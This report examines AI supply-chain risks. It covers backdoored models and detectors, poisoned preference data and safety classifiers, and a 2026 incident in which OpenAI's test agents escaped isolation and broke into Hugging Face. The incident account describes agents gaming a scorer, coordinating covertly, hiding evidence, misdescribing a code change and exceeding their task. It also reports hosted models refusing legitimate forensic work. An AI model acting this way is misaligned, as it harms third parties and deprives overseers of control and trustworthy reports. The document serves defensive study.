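An attacker can upload a harmful finished model without getting anything into somebody else's training data. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in 2023 with *PoisonGPT*. They altered GPT-J-6B, a language model from EleutherAI, so that it gave the wrong name for the first person on the moon but otherwise answered as before. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter different from EleutherAI's.

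On ToxiGen, a standard test about toxic language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is less surprising than it sounds, since ToxiGen doesn't ask about the moon. But the same difficulty applies to any benchmark, because nobody can test every fact a model might have wrong. (Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, was developing a product to prove where models come from, so it had an interest in showing the danger.)

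Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company revealed what it had done. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, people had downloaded the model just over 40 times. Huynh thought most of them knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) report another possible case in *CLIBE*. They built a detector for backdoors triggered by a general feature of the text, such as its style, and ran it on 49 popular language models from Hugging Face. One probably had a backdoor, and they sent Hugging Face their evidence. A detector with a false alarm rate of only 2% would flag about one of 49 clean models, so the flag alone is weak evidence. The evidence of odd behaviour is stronger, but Microsoft points out that innocent faults in development can also produce what looks like a backdoor.

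The two documented cases on hubs are a demonstration by researchers and a suspected backdoor of unknown origin, and neither is a confirmed attack. Barracuda, a security company, wrote in its September 2025 blog post *PoisonGPT* that nobody had yet confirmed a case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public. The malicious uploads found in 2026 relied on code or on instructions in a chat template, not on trained behaviour. Abliterated models have deliberately altered weights, but their uploaders advertise the change.

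No attack of this kind has been confirmed, although laboratory results might lead one to expect some. Most criminals have little reason to tamper with weights, because malicious code already works and gives them passwords or money straight away. An attacker who wanted to influence a model's answers might tamper with the weights instead, and that would be much harder to notice.

### How well do backdoor detectors work?

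A detector for downloaded models has to work without knowing the trigger, and usually without the training data. Researchers have tried several approaches.

Some researchers look for backdoors in a model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examine adapters, which are small files of changes to an existing model that people can publish instead of a whole new model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also looks for unusual patterns in the changes from fine-tuning.

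Other detection methods run the model to look for backdoors. Backdoored models tend to repeat parts of the data used to poison them, so Microsoft's scanner collects these fragments, tests which ones change the model's behaviour, and ranks them as possible triggers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, which it feeds back to the model as new questions.

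*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test methods for detecting backdoors. Its most successful method tries about 24,000 possible triggers and ranks them by how often each produces the bad behaviour.

| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | All, among unseen test adapters for three model families | None |
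| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All, in a run with 50 suspect models | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Microsoft | Most, but not all, of six models with an insecure-code backdoor | "Low", with no figure in its announcement |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Triggers in 2.16% of attempts; none in one of six models | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models |
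| Hughes and colleagues | Real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many wrong candidates also worked on some models |

The result for the insecure-code models comes from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which notes that the scanner offers no formal guarantee.

The perfect scores are the least informative figures in the table because the researchers made the backdoored adapters themselves, and a detector can learn features specific to one laboratory's methods. For example, the detector raised false alarms on two of the six clean models. The researchers had trained those two more slowly than the others, and the detector mistook this difference for a backdoor. The correction fixed both cases, but six models are too few to establish a false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of six clean models would still produce no false alarms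 about a quarter of the time.

The loop method's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. At a rate of two in 1,185 attempts (0.17%), a clean model would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm over 200 attempts.

The ToxScreen test included the real trigger in its list of candidates. A defender wouldn't know the trigger and would have to guess it, so finding it half the time is an optimistic result. Three other methods, which construct possible triggers rather than choosing from a list, never found the real one and instead found phrases that would make almost any model misbehave.

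*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text was related to the backdoor. The test used a single model and a simplified version of the method, but it suggests that some backdoored models leak very little about their backdoors.

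Defenders do have some advantages. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so a defender can find one with a near guess. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor tied to one politician's name was also set off by other politicians' names. When they tried to make backdoors harder to detect, the changes often stopped the backdoor from working or badly damaged the model.

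Scanning a whole hub would still be difficult. If one model in 50,000 had a backdoor, which is roughly the rate researchers found for ordinary malware, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 500 clean models for every backdoored one. For now, these tools are more useful to a laboratory examining a few important models closely.

### What could go wrong in safety research

Preference data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Developers use it to train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, so poisoned labels could teach a model the opposite. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments that planted backdoors this way, including one from 2023 that corrupted the model used to learn people's preferences. They also cite a study in which 100 poisoned examples of instructions and answers were enough to give chosen phrases a negative meaning.

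Many teams use the same few datasets. Hu and colleagues, for example, used Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data in two of their three post-training stages. Their copy was clean, but a poisoned version of a dataset like this could affect every team that downloaded it.

Safety classifiers may be an easier target because an attacker has to change only a one-word answer. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers that called harmful requests safe when the trigger appeared. For five of six base models, the strongest version mislabelled at least 70% of harmful requests when triggered, and for three of those five it mislabelled all of them. For the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was only 15%. Without the trigger, the classifiers mislabelled between 0% and 14% of harmful requests, so most of the classifiers could look acceptable in an ordinary accuracy test.

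One of these backdoors, in a classifier based on Qwen3-4B, was much less hidden than its makers intended, because 97% of randomly chosen words had the same effect as the trigger. A laboratory could catch a fault like that by adding random words to harmful test items and checking whether the labels change. This takes little effort and is worth doing before using a classifier to remove harmful text from training data, because the classifier's mistakes would pass into the next model.

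**Inherited flaws** could spread furthest, since a popular base model can have thousands of fine-tuned descendants. Whether a flaw would reach them depends on how well it survives further training. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor persisted through post-training, working on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, but the company preference that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded in the larger models.

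Making a model smaller doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain parts of their models, which cut the success rate of a backdoor against refusals from about 21% to 10% or less. The success rate of a backdoor that made answers negative fell from 46% to about 26%, but the models' general ability dropped by a similar proportion. At 90% removal, negative answers became more common than before, although the models were otherwise useless by then.

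A base model can also seem safe until someone fine-tunes it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on backdoors that fine-tuning itself activates. Someone who tested the original model would see nothing wrong, and the people who fine-tuned it might blame their own data.

Detectors that examine fine-tuning changes would probably miss a flaw inherited from the parent model, because it was there before fine-tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its parent may also miss the flaw, since both may have it. A better comparison is with a model from an unrelated family, although the two developers may still have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

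Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, since nobody can yet guarantee that a set of weights is clean. Developers can run the agent on an isolated machine, give it few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is. They don't help with a classifier that wrongly answers "safe", because that answer looks the same as a correct one. For classifiers, laboratories can have people check a sample of the labels, or run a second classifier from another model family and review the cases where the two disagree.

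## What happened when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running on its own computers. The agents were supposed to practise hacking on sample programs. Instead, hundreds of them got onto the internet and attacked the hub, apparently to find something that would help them pass the test. They were inside its systems for about two and a half days and copied private test files and some of the company's code.

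Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it.

Longer accounts followed, starting with a technical timeline that Hugging Face's engineers published on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and outside researchers released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The accounts agree on most of the events but not on why the agents acted as they did.

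### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes it as a set of 898 tasks, written mainly by university researchers and based on real flaws in popular software. In each task, the agent attacks a practice copy of a program and tries to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. When the test came out in May 2026, the best model solved 157 tasks.

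Some of the tasks are impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so most of the trouble came from agents that had no legitimate way to complete their tasks.

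These agents were also unusually persistent. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and since May some had been using it to leave messages for each other. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing this, and the staff decided they didn't need to stop it. The service broke down on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI found signs of a break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

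By the next day, agents were online and had a new message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### From exposed tokens to the hub's servers

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
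|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and ask one another for test material from Hugging Face |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open, and use it as a base |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the hub and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server processes a dataset that an agent has uploaded and reveals some of its own passwords and keys |
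| 11 July, 16:07 | A second kind of dataset makes a server run an agent's commands |
| 12 July | Agents gain high-level control in several clusters (groups of computers that work together) and copy private benchmark files |
| 13 July | Agents copy four private code repositories, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
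| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

All 14 tokens let their holder read and change files. They were probably important because the agents had no accounts of their own. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study from September, describes attempts to get past the puzzles that block automated sign-ups. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any of the agents create an account. A person could have opened a free account in minutes, so cancelling the exposed tokens might have delayed these agents but wouldn't have kept out a human attacker.

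The agents got in through a weakness in how Hugging Face handled uploaded datasets. The site has servers called dataset workers that read datasets so that people can look at rows without downloading the whole file. A dataset can include instructions for reading it, and the workers followed some that they should have rejected. The agents ran commands on 41 of these workers.

This is much like the problem with pickle files and remote code, except that the victim was the hub and not a user. Unlike a careful researcher, a hub that offers previews can't refuse to open strangers' files, so it needs to open them on machines that hold no credentials or sensitive data. Hugging Face's workers held credentials for other parts of its systems, and the agents used them to get further into those systems. According to OpenAI, it took the agents less than 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to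 controlling machines in several clusters.

### How big was the attack?

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident, gives the exact number as 17,613. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* divides it by day:

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
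| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The agents uploaded their first harmful dataset early on 11 July. So they took at least 4,914 of their actions, or 28%, before entering Hugging Face's systems, when they were mostly setting up their base elsewhere. On 11 July, they took an action about every 11 seconds.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. These failures had little effect on the outcome because hundreds of agents could try different things at once and share whatever worked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path.

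Hugging Face's defenders may also have had some luck. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators they had identified, stopped running at about the start of 12 July. They don't know why. The remaining agents were finding little of use, and interest in Hugging Face fell sharply on the message board. The attack was already weakening a day before Hugging Face ended it.

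### Why the agents chose Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test without the involvement of its maintainers. Nobody told the agents that Hugging Face had anything to do with the test, but agents in several separate runs concluded that it might store models, datasets and solutions related to their tasks.

Hugging Face was a sensible place to look because it hosts so many benchmarks, and agents had looked there before. On 13 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and searched Hugging Face because the task seemed likely to have come from there. It used a token that someone had left exposed. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens, created a repository and a small app on the site, and requested access to two gated benchmark datasets. The same reasoning led agents to the site three times in two months, though OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May were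 connected to the July break-in.

The guess was also partly right. Hugging Face held private files from CyberGym, a related collection of hacking tests, and the agents took some of them.

This is a cost of concentration that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake with a particular dataset. Someone who wants the answers to a test, but doesn't know where they are, will start with the place that has the most tests. If benchmark authors kept their private files on a hundred different servers, an attacker would first have to find the right one. (Some of those servers would also have worse security than Hugging Face.)

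The hub's datasets were also useful to the agents. One public dataset contained the 14 tokens. The agents passed commands to the captured workers through another public dataset and stored stolen material in others. Hugging Face's servers normally exchange traffic with its datasets, so the agents' traffic was probably harder to notice.

### What they reached, took and changed

The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems, but they are known to have read only a small amount of users' material. News reports nevertheless often treated the whole platform as compromised.

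| | Hugging Face's own systems | Users' material |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 41 dataset workers, full control of at least one production machine, and high-level access to several clusters | Five private or restricted datasets that seem related to ExploitGym or CyberGym |
| Taken | Four private code repositories, and credentials for the company's network, cloud services, code and messaging system | Benchmark files, including two from CyberGym of 16 MB and 731 MB, and some technical records of searches |
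| Changed | New programs started in two clusters, and a draft change to one private code repository | No tampering found with existing public models, datasets or Spaces |

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's timeline that gives the count of five datasets. On 16 July the company had mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets" and was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

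According to OpenAI's report, one agent copied the 16 MB file, encrypted it, split it into five parts and put them in a public dataset. Other agents read a few rows from private datasets, including ten from a dataset for evaluating models. The report doesn't link these rows to Hugging Face's five datasets, though the rows may well come from them.

The draft code change came closest to affecting everyone who uses the hub. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change code in a private Hugging Face repository and propose merging the change into the main version. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents described the change inaccurately, so that it looked harmless. The proposal started the repository's automatic checks, which ran the agents' code, but nobody merged the change, and it never reached the live site. If it had, it could have affected files or users that the agents never touched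 directly.

Agents did tamper with test material inside OpenAI's systems. To get a better score, they made the internal software service store their own program under the name of a trusted CyberGym program. Any test that later requested the trusted program could have received the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Pinning guards against this kind of swap.

### What does "no tampering" mean?

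Most users of the hub mainly need to know whether the agents altered the models and datasets they download. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had checked its published software and found it clean. The timeline of 27 July states more firmly that, apart from the five datasets, no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

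There are good reasons to believe this. Hugging Face could compare its own records with logs it recovered from the agents' base at Modal. OpenAI had records from the agents' side and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues think cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. These two sets of evidence are largely separate, and neither shows that a public model was altered.

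Investigators can also use repository histories to list every revision made between 9 and 13 July. A file replaced without a new revision would no longer match its recorded hash, unless the intruder could alter the record too.

The finding can't be literally true of every public dataset, because agents wrote stolen data and commands into several of them. Hugging Face presumably means that the agents didn't alter content that other people rely on.

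Changes made with a user's token are the hardest to rule out. An edit made with one of the 14 exposed tokens would look like the owner's, so Hugging Face would have to check where the request came from or ask the owner. The tokens were also in a public dataset before the agents found them, so anyone else could have used them earlier, which an investigation of the July attack doesn't cover.

Investigators can also search only the records they have. The figure of 17,600 counts the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Swarm traces, a study published on 25 September, found that agents had tried to delete evidence. It also recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had hidden in web links. The links had been public for over two months, and Hugging Face hadn't known about this particular list. However, it told the researchers that the contents duplicated material it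 already had, which supports the existing account.

The argument that the agents had no interest in changing things is less reassuring. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud services as a simulation. That counts in their favour, but the same group of agents replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's systems when they thought it would help them. They probably left public models alone because altering them would not have improved the agents' scores. An intruder with the same access but a different aim might have behaved differently.

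Nobody independent of OpenAI and Hugging Face has published a full check of the hub's files. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI not to examine the extent of the security damage. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help confirm its findings, but the two companies published the results themselves.

A laboratory that recorded a file's hash before 9 July can check that file itself, but most users probably have no earlier hash and have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. I expect that investigation to be right about popular models, because many people hold older copies and could notice a difference, but I am less sure about a dataset that ten people use.

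### Were they stealing answers?

Hugging Face concluded that the whole break-in was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. OpenAI took the same view in July, writing that its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

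Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, and would fail an agent that had only calculated it. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no proper solution to steal.

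The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer. Some tried to make the practice programs easier to attack, and others tried to fake the records of their own work. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show what the scorer checked for.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got the flag. If so, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and didn't need to break into Hugging Face to get around such a check.

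I find this account more convincing than the simpler one because Wijk and colleagues had better evidence about the agents' motives. They could read the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another. Hugging Face had a record of what the agents did, but that record would look the same whether an agent downloaded a benchmark file for the answers or for the scoring rules.

The researchers' evidence has weaknesses. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and more text than they could read, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about, and could have been deceptive. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published study, but the researchers say they noted every removal that was important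 to their conclusions.

The two explanations overlap a good deal. Both involve cheating, and some of the 700 agents may have been after answers while others were after the scorer. The difference matters most for deciding what to protect. If attackers want only solutions, a benchmark's authors can keep the answer file somewhere safe and leave the rest on the hub. If attackers also want to know how a test is scored, they have reason to steal scoring code and records of past runs, which researchers often share freely.

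Sources also disagree about whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. Forlini wrote in July that the agents didn't know they were hacking and were just completing a task. But in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. Swarm traces likewise reports that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive, and that one agent labelled stolen credentials "LOOT".

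### Hosted models refused to help investigate

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security warnings. The company then had to work out what more than 17,000 actions had done. Much of the material was encrypted or split into fragments, and reading it by hand would have taken days.

The company first sent the logs to leading AI models run by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked many of the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

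Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours. Running the model locally also meant Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the hosted models had not refused the requests.

A few weeks later, safeguards against hacking also interfered with METR and Redwood's analysis, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these safeguards. They called this access crucial for their work.

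On 16 July Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model without any. The model actually belonged to a leading American laboratory, which had turned off its safeguards for a test. Hugging Face's complaint still holds, since the defenders faced restrictions that the attackers didn't. But it said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Removing them for everyone would also help attackers. A more limited answer is to give known defenders special access, and after the attack OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this.

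Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose a capable model and have it ready to run before they need it. For a laboratory, this should include a copy of the weights on its own disks. Most people would download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, which may be impossible or unwise during an attack on Hugging Face.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

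Two days later an alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators traced it to ExploitGym and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored online. A week after the attack ended, Hugging Face confirmed that it had since replaced two of those credentials. It had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its own investigation.

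OpenAI blocked the test, shut down the research model and placed its weights in restricted storage. It also reduced its research systems' internet access and extended its automatic monitoring of what models write while reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But staff had seen a warning in June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert might not have helped.

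### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face listed its main repairs on 16 July:

- It closed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing.
- It removed the agents' access and rebuilt the machines they had taken over.
- It cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters.
- It changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

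The last of these suggests that the timing of the attack mattered. The agents first got in early on a Saturday and lost access that Monday. The company doesn't say how long warnings went unread, but most of the damage happened over the weekend.

Closing the two weaknesses prevents the same attack from working again, but the next dataset format could still be unsafe because the site has to read files from millions of strangers. The tighter cluster rules and new credentials may be more valuable in the long run if they limit what an attacker can reach after taking over a worker.

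Hugging Face also reported the attack to the police and advised all users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. Its own repairs don't cover these steps. Ayrey found so many working credentials in the hub's public datasets that another attacker seeking exposed tokens would have many places to look.

Replacing credentials proved useful in September. The links that *Swarm traces* discovered contained Hugging Face access keys. Anyone who found the links in the previous two months could have copied the keys, but Hugging Face had revoked all of them in July.

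## What does a hub failure do to safety evaluations?

To produce a safety score, a researcher typically downloads a set of prompts, sends them to a model, runs code that judges the answers, and reports the share that were harmful. A hub failure can change the prompts between papers, let them leak into a model's training data, break the scoring code, or make a file disappear. A missing file often stops the run, but the other failures usually leave a score that looks normal.

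### When the test set changes

If a model gives harmful answers to 20 of the 500 prompts in a test, its failure rate is 4.0%. The standard error, which estimates how much that rate would vary across different sets of 500 similar prompts, is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or about 0.9 percentage points.

Suppose a model fails 20 of the 500 prompts in a safety benchmark, or 4%. The benchmark's maintainers then remove 50 prompts they consider flawed, including 10 that the model failed. The next team to test the model gets 10 failures out of 450, or 2.2%. The failure rate has almost halved, although the model and its answers are unchanged.

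Dropping 50 random prompts would have removed about two failures and left the rate at 4.0%. The rate fell because the model failed on 20% of the flawed prompts, five times its average. This could easily happen in practice, since a badly written prompt can confuse the model or the judge.

Suppose the second team tests a newer model on the 450 prompts and finds 14 failures, or 3.1%. That is slightly worse than the older model's 2.2% on the same prompts, but it would look like an improvement if compared with the published 4.0%.

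The whole fall from 4.0% to 2.2% comes from the removed prompts, but the standard errors don't show this. If the two results came from independent samples, the fall would be about 1.6 standard errors, which a careful reader might wrongly put down to chance. In a test ten times as large with the same proportions, it would be about 5 standard errors and would falsely look conclusive.

The lower rate may well be the better estimate of how the model behaves, but readers can't compare it with another score unless each paper states which revision of the test set it used. If the first team saved its result for each prompt, anyone can recompute its score on the remaining 450 prompts without running the model again.

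Inspect Evals, the shared collection of tests that many safety researchers use, gives each of its more than 200 tasks a version such as 3-A. According to its *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change to the data, prompts or scoring could affect results, and the letter changes when users have to run the task differently.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two changes made in February 2026 to MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. On 19 February the maintainers dropped one competition because it was no longer available, and a week later they raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. A model tested after that might score higher only because it had more time. To compare it fairly with an older model, a laboratory has to rerun the older model on the new version or test the newer model on the old one,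 and either can be expensive.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* tells users that results with the same version number are comparable. This is true only if the maintainers know about every change. An example in UK AISI's guide to Inspect loads a question set from Hugging Face by name, without specifying a revision. If the set's owner edited it, a task written this way would contain different questions under the same version number. Pinning the dataset to a specific revision would prevent this.

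*The Moving Target* (2026), which tracks how trust benchmark scores change between model releases, is a good example of full reporting. For every score, it specifies the model's repository and exact revision, the numerical precision, the chat template and a fixed sample of 200 test items. A safety paper should also give the revision of its scoring code and the version of any model it uses as a judge.

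### When the scoring code breaks

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the code behind 31 safety benchmarks, 27 of which had public repositories. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). They were all the benchmarks on these topics that the researchers could find from 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 1 November 2024. For comparison, the researchers also collected 382 other safety papers, 168 of which had public repositories.

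Automated tools graded the code and measured how actively its owners maintained it. Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, then independently tried to install and run each benchmark on a server with four graphics processors. They followed each repository's instructions and gave up on a benchmark after four hours. The testing took more than 220 hours. When the two testers got different results, the study used the better one, so it probably overstates how well the benchmarks run.

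Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. Converting the study's percentages into counts gives:

| Outcome | Benchmarks (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Ran as published | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 9 |
| Did not run within four hours | 3 |
| Had no code to run | 7 |

Chu and colleagues describe the other 61% as needing modifications, but that figure includes the seven benchmarks with no code. Half of the 24 with code ran as published. The usual problems were mismatched software library versions and references to folders that did not exist. Only 16% of the benchmarks had flawless installation instructions.

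The code did not get noticeably better over the two years, but the study could easily have missed an improvement because it had only two benchmarks from the first half of 2023 and three from the second half of 2024. Benchmark code scored slightly better than the code of the other safety papers, so these problems are not limited to benchmarks.

Broken code can affect a published score because each team has to make its own repairs. For example, 21 of the 27 repositories used OpenAI's Python library, and six of those had not properly adapted to version 1.0.0, which changed how programs call OpenAI's models. One tester rewrote the calls, while the other wrote code to make the old calls work or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks running, and either could have published results under the benchmark's name without mentioning the repair. The study did not measure whether the different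 repairs led to different scores.

The researchers used citations per day as a rough measure of a benchmark's adoption. The strongest predictor was the prominence of the benchmark's best-known author, with a correlation of 0.71 between citation rate and that author's h-index, which rises with the number of widely cited papers a person has written. Benchmarks with runnable code also had more citations than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). Benchmarks whose code needed repairs had no significant advantage, and neither did those with better-written code.

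These are correlations in a small group. Prominent researchers may make better benchmarks, and people can cite a benchmark without running it. But the results suggest that popularity is a poor guide to code quality.

The sample ends in November 2024, so it leaves out two years of newer benchmarks. It also covers faults in code repositories rather than tampering, and provides little evidence about datasets on Hugging Face.

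Shared collections have probably reduced the need for separate repairs since then. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, names Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as the maintainer. A team that uses the collection doesn't have to fix a benchmark's original code. A mistake in the shared version would affect everyone who used it, but they would all have the same mistake, and one correction would fix it.

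### When a file is missing

MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, is no longer available from its original source. According to Inspect Evals, it was removed after a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving. Teams without a saved copy have to leave the test out or use an unofficial copy, which may not match the original.

If maintainers drop only the part of a benchmark that a hub failure made unavailable, the benchmark still produces a score, but a slightly different one. MLE-bench, for example, draws on 75 competitions. If they all count equally, losing one can move the average by at most about 1.4 points, which matters only when two models have close scores.

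Inspect Evals makes it fairly easy for a laboratory to keep its own copies of test data. Users can download the data on one machine and move it to another that has no network access, as long as both have the same version of the software. The maintainers suggest having 100 GB of free disk space to run the collection, so storage should not be much of an obstacle.

### When the questions leak into training

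A public test can enter training data by accident, because developers collect huge amounts of web text and people quote, copy and translate test questions online. Filtering that text for quality can make the problem worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, found that some filters rank test questions above most other web text. If a developer uses such a filter to keep the top-ranked 5% of documents, a leaked question becomes about 20 times more likely to appear in a batch of training data.

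Training a model on test questions raises its score. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. The more copies the text contained, the better the models performed.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning. A model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. When trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average from 42.5% to 61.2%, so the leaked questions gave more than half of that improvement with about 1% of the data.

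*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provided more direct evidence by testing four public base models, which had not been post-trained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the official answer.

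Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
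| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is too harsh in one respect, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It may also be too lenient, because a model can benefit from having seen a question that it doesn't recite.

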